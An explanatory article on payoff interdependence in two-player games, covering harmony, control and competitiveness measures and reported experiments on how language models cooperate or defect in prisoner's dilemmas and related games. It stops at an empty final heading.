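# How payoff interdependence shapes competition and cooperation between language-model agents

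## Mixed-motive games and how language models are made to play them

Payoff interdependence is how, and how much, one player's payoff depends on the choices of others. A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of a round, and the player may be a person, a company or a computer program. The subject is part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Social psychologists have studied it in people since the 1940s, and in the last few years researchers have run the same games on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now deploy these models as agents that carry out tasks for a user, and the agents have begun to interact with one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to emerging marketplaces where AI agents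 negotiate on both sides of a sale.

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent both do better with a deal than without one, but disagree about the price. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts systems of language-model agents into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive ones, and describes most realistic settings as a blend of cooperation and competition.

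### The prisoner's dilemma, worked through

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Two players with two actions each produce four combinations, which fit in a small table called the payoff matrix. The table below shows the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs usually used in work on language models. Affonso uses these numbers, as do Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. In each cell the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

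| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) = 3 for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) = 1 for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) = 0 for cooperating against a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

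A best reply is the action that gives you the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best reply in both cases, which makes it a dominant action, so you don't need to guess what the other player will do. The other player faces the same payoffs, so defection is dominant for them too.

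A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and one-sided cooperation is not one because the cooperator can raise theirs from 0 to 1.

Total welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when one defects, and 2 when both defect, so the equilibrium has the lowest total in the table. Switching from cooperation to defection lowers the total because the other player loses more than the defector gains. If the other player cooperates, the defector gains 2 points and the other loses 3. If the other player defects, the gain is 1 point and the loss is 4.

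### Five games between shared and opposed interests

Small changes to the matrix produce quite different games. Swapping the two highest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual cooperation pays 5 and defecting against a cooperator pays 3, gives a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Swapping the two lowest payoffs instead gives chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The table shows these games alongside a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. In games with a cooperative action, that action is A.

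| Game | Both A | You A, other B | You B, other A | Both B | Nash equilibria in fixed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | Both A; both B |
| Stag hunt | 5, 5 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Both A; both B |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | One A and one B, either way round |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | Both B |
| Zero-sum (matching pennies) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | None |

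The rows run from fully shared to fully opposed interests. In the common-interest game, both players rank the four outcomes identically, and the only thing that can go wrong is that they fail to coordinate. In the stag hunt, both players still prefer the same outcome, but trust matters because A yields either 5 or nothing, while B always yields at least 1. In chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so the best reply is always to do the opposite of the other player. The prisoner's dilemma is closer to pure conflict than chicken because each player is tempted to defect whatever the other does.

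In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, and an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. The only equilibrium is a mixed strategy in which both players choose A or B at random with equal probability. The correlation between the two players' payoffs, one of several numerical measures of interdependence, puts these five matrices in the same order, though different payoffs could change where the middle games fall.

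Psychologists often reserve the term social dilemma for games in which defection is dominant but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Of the five games, only the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Van Lange (2013) objects that this strict definition leaves out other games that also set self-interest against the collective interest. In chicken, for example, driving straight is not dominant, but each player is tempted to do it when the other swerves, and if both drive straight, each gets 0 instead of 3.

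### Where the idea came from

Morton Deutsch's doctoral thesis, *The effects of cooperation and competition upon group process* (1948), studied what happens when people's goals depend on one another. *Ten Major Scientific Contributions* (Coleman, 2018) recounts that Deutsch distinguished cooperative goals, which are positively linked, from competitive goals, which are negatively linked. In half of the introductory psychology classes used for the early studies, students competed within their group for grades on a curve. In the other half, every member of a group received the group's average. Students graded on a curve tended to treat disagreements as fights to win or lose, while those with a shared grade tended to treat them as problems to solve together. Deutsch later studied mixed-motive conflicts, which can become cooperative or competitive, and found that cooperation tends to lead to more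 cooperation and competition to more competition.

John Thibaut and Harold Kelley brought the payoff matrix into this work with interdependence theory, which they set out in 1959 and completed in 1978. The theory treats everyday relationships as games of the kind tabulated above, and the textbook chapter *Social Exchange Theory* presents the two-by-two matrix as Thibaut and Kelley's central analytical tool. The theory describes situations partly by their correspondence of interests, which *Fostering Attachment Security* defines as the degree to which what is good for one person is also good for the partner. This is the same scale that runs from common-interest games to zero-sum games. Kelley and Thibaut also allowed that people may not act on the payoffs as given, because someone who cares about a partner, or resents one, is in effect playing a different matrix.

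### One round with a language model

A language model takes in and produces text, so researchers have to describe the game in words and convert the model's answer into a move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues publish their whole prompt, which makes their study a convenient example. Their player is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

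Each round begins with a message from the researchers' program. It describes a repeated game against a fixed opponent, lists the four outcomes with the points for each side, and gives a 70% chance that another round will follow. It also includes a record of both players' moves in up to ten recent rounds. The message ends with instructions to consider what the opponent is likely to do and which action best serves the model's own long-run interest, and to finish the reply with one line naming "Cooperate" or "Defect". The program reads the move from that line, takes the opponent's move, looks up both payoffs in the matrix, adds the round to the record and sends the next message. Every game stops after thirty rounds, but the messages do not mention this limit.

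The model's only memory between messages is the record, and its training does not continue during the game. A payoff of 5 can therefore affect play only as text, and only to the extent that the model acts on the goal in the prompt. Affonso's record includes past payoffs, but the one that Tirapongprasert and colleagues show the model does not, so the model has to work them out from the moves.

Other experimenters fill in the same template differently, and its wording can change results a good deal. Affonso replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters such as J and F, shuffles them between games, shows the full history and announces the number of rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with the actions Blue and Yellow, a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and the explicit objective of maximising total points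 over 100 rounds. In the ten-round design of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), when the program cannot read a reply, it asks once more and then records a defection, so a model with sloppy formatting will look more competitive than it is.

### Opponents and outcome measures

The opponent may be a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a simple program that follows a fixed rule. Common programs are always-cooperate, always-defect, a random chooser, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) combines self-play with these four programs and tests one model each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, with 30 runs per condition. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*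 (2025) enters models in a tournament against 240 fixed-rule programs.

When a model plays against a fixed program, a researcher can work out the best reply and check whether the model found it. But fixed programs cannot adapt, so these games reveal little about how two models would treat each other. Self-play and cross-play show this, but each player's behaviour then depends partly on the other's.

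The usual outcome measures can diverge, as they do in one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23.

- Its cooperation rate, the share of its decisions that were cooperative, was 7 out of 30, or 23%.
- Its own payoff was 7 × 3 + 23 × 5 = 136 points. Defecting throughout would have earned it 150.
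- The two players' total was 157 points, 87% of the 180 that full cooperation would have produced. The opponent's share was 21.

So the model's cooperation rate was low, but the total was fairly high and very unequally split. If the opponent had also defected in those 23 rounds, the model's cooperation rate would have been the same, but the total would have dropped to 88.

A further measure compares play with equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, take the frequencies with which both players chose each action and compute the shortest distance to any Nash equilibrium of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, if p and q are the two players' cooperation rates, this reduces to

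$$d = \sqrt{2(p^2 + q^2)}$$

which is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. The game just described scores 1.45, nearly all of it due to the opponent. A high score means a departure from equilibrium, which in this game is good for the players. A low one does not guarantee skilful play either, because the measure ignores the order of moves. In matching pennies Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found models that simply alternated between the two actions. That matches the equilibrium frequencies perfectly, and in some games one player won every round at a distance of zero.

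Cooperation rates need similar care because they depend on a model's opponents. Affonso reports rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, whatever its opponent had just done. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. It played only against fixed programs, and its overall rate would presumably have been far lower against a more hostile set of them, even with no change in the model.

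### Competition that the payoffs reward, and competition beyond them

Defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is competitive behaviour, but it is weak evidence of rivalry, because a player who cares only about its own points and one who wants to finish ahead would both defect. Telling them apart requires a choice in which a player must give up points to get ahead. The stag hunt comes close to offering one. If your partner plays A, switching from A to B lowers your payoff from 5 to 3 but puts you 3 points ahead. However, a player might also choose B out of caution, because it fears that its partner will choose B.

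Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) remove that doubt in *neuralFOMO* by letting the model alone decide both sides' points. One option gave the model 5 points and its peer 7; another gave the model 4 and the peer 2. GPT-5-mini chose the second, giving up 1 point and leaving its peer with 5 fewer, and explained that the first would leave it worse off by comparison. The points themselves don't reward that choice, but the prompt may have encouraged it. It presented the exercise as a 100-point evaluation alongside another model, which a model could reasonably read as an instruction to come out ahead. If so, GPT-5-mini was pursuing the goal it had been given, and the experiment measured the effect of the framing more than any preference for winning.

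A model's mistakes can also look like rivalry. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied a model playing a repeated game against tit-for-tat, where its best action was to cooperate because tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round. The model gave the best action an average probability of 0.71 before reasoning and only 0.35 after. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a program that always defects, and it kept defecting even though this lowered its own payoff.

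## Measuring how closely the players' payoffs are tied together

Ordering games from fully shared to fully opposed interests mixes up how much the other player's choice affects your payoff with whether the two payoffs rise and fall together. Suppose two players each have a button that gives the other 4 points and has no effect on the payoff of whoever presses it. Each player's payoff depends entirely on the other's choice, but the two payoffs are unrelated. Payoffs are also unrelated when neither player can affect the other, so measuring whether they move together can't distinguish the two cases. The amount of control each player has over the other's payoff needs a separate measure.

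### Who controls your payoff

Kelley and Thibaut split each player's payoff into three parts. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) explains and applies their method. The parts are own control (originally "reflexive control"), partner control ("fate control") and joint control ("behaviour control"), with the newer names used here because they are easier to remember. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the three parts are as follows.

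- **Own control** is the effect of your choice on your payoff, averaged over what the other player might do. Defecting gives you 5 or 1, an average of 3. Cooperating gives you 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. The difference is 1.5 in favour of defecting.
- **Partner control** is the effect of the other player's choice on your payoff. If they cooperate you get 3 or 5, an average of 4, and if they defect you get 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. The difference is 3.5.
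- **Joint control** is the part that depends on the combination. You average 2 when the two choices match and 2.5 when they differ, so the difference is −0.5.

You can rebuild any cell of the matrix by starting from your average payoff of 2.25 and adding or subtracting half of each difference. For mutual cooperation this gives 2.25 − 0.75 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 3.

The squares of the three differences are 2.25, 12.25 and 0.25, so own control accounts for 15% of the variation in your payoff, partner control for 83% and joint control for 2%. Because the game is symmetric, your choice also changes the other player's payoff by 3.5 on average. It changes your own by only 1.5, so defecting lowers the total payoff.

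### Whether the payoffs move together

The economist Daniel Zizzo proposed a measure for the other question. Game harmony, as Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, defines it for two players, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their payoffs across all the outcomes of a game:

$$G = \frac{\sum_w (a_w - \bar a)(b_w - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_w (a_w - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_w (b_w - \bar b)^2}}$$

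Here *a* and *b* are the two players' payoffs in outcome *w*, and the bars mark averages. The result is −1 in a zero-sum game, where one player's payoff always falls as the other's rises, and +1 if the two payoffs rise and fall in exact proportion.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoff averages 2.25 across the four outcomes. When both players cooperate, each is 0.75 above average, and when both defect, each is 1.25 below. When only one defects, the defector is 2.75 above and the cooperator 2.25 below. The products of the two players' deviations in each outcome sum to 0.5625 − 6.1875 − 6.1875 + 1.5625 = −10.25. Each player's squared deviations sum to 14.75, so harmony is −10.25 / 14.75, or about −0.69.

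The three kinds of control lead to the same figure. In a symmetric game with two actions,

$$G = \frac{2 \times \text{own} \times \text{partner} + \text{joint}^2}{\text{own}^2 + \text{partner}^2 + \text{joint}^2}$$

With own control of −1.5 (negative because it favours defecting), partner control of 3.5 and joint control of −0.5, the numerator is again −10.25 and the denominator 14.75. The formula shows that the conflict arises because the action that helps you hurts the other player. It also gives 0 for the two buttons, where there is only partner control.

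The table shows both measures for the five games introduced earlier. Positive own and partner control favour action A, which is the cooperative action in the games that have one. Positive joint control means you do better when the choices match.

| Game | Own control | Partner control | Joint control | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1 |
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +0.39 |
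| Chicken | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.08 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| Matching pennies (the player who wants a match) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma use the same four payoff values, and partner control is 3.5 in all three. The players are equally dependent on each other by this measure, but harmony ranges from +0.39 to −0.69 across the games.

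Kelley and Thibaut measured shared interest with the index of correspondence. Zizzo describes harmony as related to this index but simpler and more general. Zizzo shows that harmony rises whenever both players give some positive weight to each other's payoff, so it can measure both the game and how the players see it.

Harmony is deliberately calculated from every outcome, including ones that sensible players would avoid. In *Game Harmony*, Zizzo (2000) points out that a measure based only on equilibrium payoffs would find no conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, because its one equilibrium pays both players the same.

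### Splitting a game into a shared part and a contested part

Any two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. To get the common-interest part, give both players half the sum of their payoffs in each cell. To get the zero-sum part, give each player half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. For the prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
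|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Most of the variation in your payoff from cell to cell is in the zero-sum part. The squared deviations add up to 2.25 in the common-interest part and 12.5 in the zero-sum part, for the same total of 14.75 as before. The zero-sum part therefore accounts for 12.5 / 14.75, or about 85%, of the variation. Harmony equals the common-interest share minus the zero-sum share, which is 15% minus 85%, or −0.69 using unrounded shares. This equality is exact in every game where both players' payoffs vary by the same amount. The zero-sum share is about 31% in the stag hunt and 54% in chicken.

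Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use this split to work out what two players should each receive if they can make a binding agreement and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they pick the same place. The beach is the dominant choice for both, so the $3 vendor earns $300 and the $1 vendor earns $100. If the $1 vendor went to the airport instead, the $3 vendor would earn $600 and the $1 vendor $80. The total would rise from $400 to $680, but the vendor who moved would earn $20 less.

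In Kalai and Kalai's solution, the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, the players first take the best cell of the common-interest part and split its $680 total equally, for $340 each. They then adjust for bargaining strength by the value of the zero-sum part, which is the amount the stronger player can guarantee in it whatever the other does. Here that value is $100 in favour of the $3 vendor, who ends up with $440 while the other gets $240. The vendor at the beach pays the other $160 to reach this split. In the prisoner's dilemma, the zero-sum part has a value of 0, so each player gets 3 with no payment.

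The coco value requires enforceable agreements and a currency that both players value in the same way, and many interactions lack one or both. In the longer *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai add that the split works for any number of players but the coco value works only for two, because the guaranteed value of a zero-sum game is defined only for two players.

Without payments, the relative size of the two parts matters more. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) measure it in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*. They subtract each player's average payoff, then calculate the share of the remaining variation that is in the zero-sum part. This index is 0 for a common-interest game, 1 for a zero-sum game, and 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma above.

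Demuynck and colleagues use three games to show how far this departs from Kalai and Kalai's approach. All three have a coco value of 95 for one player and 145 for the other. The first is a version of the hot-dog game, with an index of 0.514. In the second, the second player gets exactly 50 more than the first in every cell, so the same outcome is best for both, and the index is 0. In the third, the players' total payoff stays between 160 and 240 while individual payoffs range from −220 to 420, and the index is 0.997. With side payments, the players should reach the same result in all three games. Without them, players in the third game, which is nearly zero-sum, have very little to agree on.

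The index also copes better with groups. For more than two players, Zizzo averages the correlations over all pairs. In a symmetric zero-sum game with ten players that average is only −0.11, because when one player gains, the loss is spread over nine others. The index of Demuynck and colleagues is still 1. They also work it out for a public goods game, in which *N* players each decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, and every unit contributed pays α to everyone:

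$$\text{index} = \frac{N-1}{(\alpha N - 1)^2 + (N-1)}$$

With four players and α = 0.4, this gives 0.89. With ten players and the same α, it drops to 0.5, because each unit now creates 4 units of benefit instead of 1.6.

### Rapoport's index

For the prisoner's dilemma alone there is an older and simpler number. Anatol Rapoport, who ran some of the best-known early experiments on the game, divided the gain from mutual cooperation by the full range of payoffs:

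$$K = \frac{R - P}{T - S}$$

With the usual payoffs, K = (3 − 1) / (5 − 0) = 0.4. When K is near 1, mutual cooperation yields almost as much as exploiting the other player, and when K is near 0, it is hardly better than mutual defection.

K and harmony are nearly the same measure. In a prisoner's dilemma without joint control, harmony equals (K² − 1) / (K² + 1), which is −0.72 for K = 0.4. The actual harmony is −0.69 because of the small joint component.

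K and harmony also share a weakness, which is that they can stay the same when the incentives to defect change. If R rises from 3 to 4 and P from 1 to 2, while T stays at 5 and S at 0, K is still 0.4 and harmony is still −0.69. But defecting against a cooperator now gains 1 point instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector loses 2 points instead of 1. A player therefore has less reason to defect than before if they expect the other to cooperate, and more if they expect the other to defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that several experiments have found different cooperation rates in games with the same K.

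### How well the measures predict human cooperation

Zizzo and Jonathan Tan had people play a range of games and compared average cooperation in each game with its harmony. Zizzo summarises the correlations, which ranged from 0.557 to 0.962 depending on the dataset and on which outcome counted as cooperative. They were above 0.8 for a set of well-known games that included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and several trust games, above 0.55 for randomly generated games, and between 0.579 and 0.627 for a set of ten games, eight of them random, in which each player had three actions. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (2002) reports that harmony explained two thirds or more of the differences in average cooperation between well-known games. Zizzo and Tan could explain around half of the differences in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games*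 (2007), where they broke the data down by experiment, country and what players had learned.

The figures for well-known games probably make the measure look better than it is. Cooperating can be the best reply in a stag hunt or a coordination game, but never in a prisoner's dilemma. Completely selfish players would therefore cooperate more in the harmonious games, and harmony would predict cooperation even if it had no influence of its own. The weaker results for random games are consistent with this explanation.

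Comparing prisoner's dilemmas only with one another removes the problem, because defection is dominant in all of them. Zizzo reanalysed the data that Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965 and found that harmony explained about 80% of the variance in behaviour. However, Rapoport and Chammah's subjects played the same game repeatedly. Repetition can make cooperation profitable for selfish players too, and how profitable it is depends on the same four payoffs.

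Gächter and colleagues ran a cleaner test using one-shot games. They designed eight prisoner's dilemmas that varied three quantities separately: the temptation to defect against a cooperator, (T − R)/T; the risk of cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P; and the efficiency gain from mutual cooperation, (R − P)/R. One group of students and one group of online workers played all eight without learning the results between games. Another 1,609 online workers each played a single game.

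Harmony can be calculated from the payoffs Gächter and colleagues used, though they did not calculate it themselves. It runs from −0.96 to −0.49 across the eight games. Its correlation with the cooperation rate is 0.92 for the students, 0.75 for the workers who played all eight games and 0.65 for those who played only one. Rapoport's index does about as well, at 0.92, 0.68 and 0.75 for the same three groups. With eight data points these correlations are rough, but they suggest that people respond to how much the payoffs conflict even when selfish players would always defect. The response is modest, with students cooperating 49% of the time in the most harmonious game and 28% in the least.

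The evidence is less clear on which part of the payoffs people respond to. In all of Gächter and colleagues' experiments, cooperation rose with the efficiency gain. Temptation affected only people who saw several games, and risk had no detectable effect. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had concluded from 96 earlier studies that risk best explained cooperation in one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data, keeping only games that had the strict order of payoffs and the highest total under mutual cooperation. The estimated effect of risk fell from −0.255 to −0.045 and was no longer significant. This weakens Mengel's conclusion but does not settle the question, because the reanalysis included only 36 of the 73 games. The disagreement also matters for the competitiveness index, which Demuynck and colleagues found correlated 0.64 with risk, −0.32 with efficiency and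 hardly at all with temptation in Mengel's data. If risk has little effect on people, much of the variation in the index between prisoner's dilemmas may also have little effect on them.

An experiment by Wildschut and Insko tests the control measures more directly. They gave 398 students a single choice in one of three games. In the first, each player could move their own payoff by 20 points and the other's by 40. The second halved one player's influence over the other's payoff, and the third doubled one player's influence over their own. Harmony is −0.80 in the equal game and −0.95 in both unequal ones, and competitive choices rose accordingly, from 57% to 73%. In the unequal games, players with more control competed 80% of the time and those with less control 65%, whichever kind of control it was. Harmony can't account for this difference because it is a single number for the whole game,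 but the control measures at least show which player is in the stronger position.

### Where the measures break down

Harmony doesn't change if you multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to them. This helps when two agents' payoffs are in different units, such as one company's profit and another's customer ratings. The drawback is that a game over pennies and a game over millions get the same score. The competitiveness index does change if you rescale only one player's payoffs. Counting one player's points in tenths, which makes their payoffs ten times larger, moves the index for the prisoner's dilemma from 0.85 to 0.57. As that player's numbers grow further, the index approaches 0.5 for any game. The index is meaningful only when a point is worth about the same to both players.

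Harmony also depends on how the actions are listed. Giving each player a second action identical to "defect" doesn't change the situation, but it moves harmony from −0.69 to −0.62. Duplicating "cooperate" instead moves it to −0.77. Zizzo's remedy is to merge equivalent actions before calculating harmony. This is easy with two actions but harder when agents negotiate in ordinary language, because somebody has to decide which offers count as different.

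A more serious problem is that harmony counts every outcome equally, including those that players are unlikely to reach. For example, suppose the prisoner's dilemma had a third action that made both players lose 10 points whenever either used it. Using it would never help a player, but harmony would rise from −0.69 to +0.93 because most of the variation in payoffs would come from a loss that both want to avoid. The higher figure reflects a real shared interest, like that of two countries with nuclear weapons in not using them, but it is a poor guide to how the players will treat each other in the part of the game they actually play.

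Finally, harmony has no fixed relationship to incentives. Suppose we subtract 5 points from each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player cooperates. Both players then get −2 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does, and 1 if both defect. Defecting still gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, so a selfish player has the same reasons to defect. But the players' payoffs are now identical in every outcome, and harmony has risen from −0.69 to +1. For a player who cares only about its own points, harmony measures how much selfish play harms the other player and has no bearing on which action to choose.

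Zizzo and Tan (2011), in *Game harmony*, see it as an advantage that the measure needs no assumptions about rationality, beliefs or concern for others. That seems fair for predicting people, who cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas where selfish players would not. But we can't assume that harmony's success with people will carry over to a language model, which may follow its own payoff more or less strictly than they do. The self-interest level instead starts from incentives. It is the largest share of their own reward that players could each keep, with the rest going to the others, before they would gain by defecting.

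### Measuring the players instead of the game

All these numbers describe a payoff matrix, but two players can treat each other well or badly in the same matrix. Alignment, meaning how far one player serves another's interests, can also run in only one direction. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1. Alice's payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and Bob's is his number minus hers. Bob helps Alice when he raises his own payoff, but Alice hurts Bob when she raises hers. Harmony is exactly 0 in this game. One proposed alternative ranks a player's actions by how much they benefit that player, ranks them again by how much they benefit the other, and compares the two rankings. By this measure, Bob is perfectly aligned with Alice, and Alice is completely misaligned with Bob.

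Another proposal scores what a player did by its effect on your payoff. With your own action held fixed, the score places your payoff on a scale from the worst the other player could have given you (0) to the best (1). In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects always scores 0 and someone who cooperates always scores 1. The score doesn't account for motive, so in chicken, a driver who swerves because you are driving straight also scores 1, even though swerving was simply their best reply.

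Another measure scores the players together, by where their total payoff falls between the lowest total the game allows (0) and the highest (1). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation 1. One-sided defection scores 0.75, even though the cooperator receives nothing and the defector would score 0 on the previous measure. In the thirty-round game described earlier, where DeepSeek's model earned 136 points and its always-cooperating opponent 21, the score would be 0.81.

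## Two-player experiments: the type of game and the size of its payoffs

Game harmony, which measures how closely players' payoffs rise and fall together, predicts fairly well in which games people cooperate. The first broad comparison using language models, run on models that are now several generations old, did not find that two models do better together in games with higher harmony.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,224 games of ten rounds each, against one another and against copies of themselves. The prompts gave only the payoffs, the record of earlier rounds and two actions labelled F and J, with no story. The models answered with a single token (a word or part of one), so they could not write out their reasoning. The games came from six families, listed here from the highest scores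 to the lowest.

| Family | What the players face | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | One outcome is best for both players | 324 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 63 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing correctly | 171 |
| Cyclic | Best replies lead round in a circle | 162 |
| Biased | Both gain by coordinating, but they prefer different outcomes | 396 |
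| Second-best | Both do better if they jointly settle for their second-best payoff | 108 |

A model's score was its points as a percentage of the most it could have earned if both players had served its interests. Scores are hard to compare across families of games because both players can score 100% only in win-win games. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two players who always cooperate score 60% each. But this limit makes it more surprising that the prisoner's dilemma ranked second, and it can't explain why the biased games ranked near the bottom.

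The best-known biased game is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose an evening together is worth 5 to the one who gets their choice and 3 to the other, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Harmony is then +0.78, compared with −0.69 for the prisoner's dilemma. The models did worse than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the players' interests are much closer.

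The control measures explain this better than harmony does. Joint control, the part of a player's payoff that depends on the combination of choices, accounts for 2% of the variation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can ignore its partner and defect. In the battle of the sexes it accounts for 89%, so the better action depends on what the other player does. People often solve this problem by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 failed to alternate with it. With the payoffs above, a player who always chooses their favourite would match an alternating partner in half the rounds and average 2.5 points, while one who takes turns would average 4. GPT-4 could predict the program's moves, and it coordinated better when the researchers asked for a prediction before each choice.

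GPT-4's good results in the prisoner's dilemma came mostly from defecting. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This held when Akata and colleagues reordered or relabelled the options and when they replaced points with dollars or coins. When they told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do, it also defected throughout, which is the best reply. It resumed cooperating, in round 3, only when they mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. A high score in this family of games therefore showed that a model served its own interests, but was little evidence of whether two such models would do well together.

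### What newer models do

Language models now have little trouble working out the equilibrium of a two-by-two game. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on all 144 types of game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings, but each game appears four times among these because swapping the names of either player's two actions doesn't change the game.

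The models had to name all the Nash equilibria in fixed actions, of which a game may have none, one or two. GPT-3.5 answered 34% of the questions perfectly when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o answered 80%. Three models trained to reason at length scored higher, with 93% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 98% for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 99% for Qwen3-32B. Wang and colleagues also presented each game through five stories about subjects such as business and law, and combined several games into one problem. Many models' answers varied with the story, and even o3-mini struggled as the number of games grew.

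A model's ability to solve a game on paper does not determine how it will play. For example, the battle of the sexes has two pure-strategy equilibria, and a player who can identify both still has to guess which one the other player is aiming for.

The baseline results in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) show how more recent models play. The researchers ran single-round games without a story, told the models to maximise their own points, and had them reason in writing before giving a probability for each action. The table lists your payoffs when both players cooperate, only you cooperate, only you defect, and both defect, in that order. Harmony is calculated from these payoffs.

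| Game | Your payoffs | Harmony | Typical play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 0, 3, 1 | −0.80 | Defect almost every time |
| Stag hunt | 5, 0, 3, 3 | +0.29 | Hunt the stag at a high rate |
| Chicken | 0, −1, 1, −10 | +0.95 | Swerve about 90% of the time |

Eight of the nine models defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma. The ninth, GPT-4o, was by far the oldest and chose more or less at random. Recent models had also defected almost every time in CoopEval, which tested ways to sustain cooperation.

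Cooperation rises with harmony in this table, but, as with people in the well-known games, selfishness alone could explain the pattern. The 90% in chicken is exactly the equilibrium probability. If the other driver swerves 90% of the time, swerving and driving straight both earn you −0.1 on average (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). The models appear to have calculated these answers. Chicken resembles the battle of the sexes in that each player prefers a different equilibrium, but players can't take turns in a single round, so these results don't show whether current models would coordinate better than GPT-4 did.

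### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

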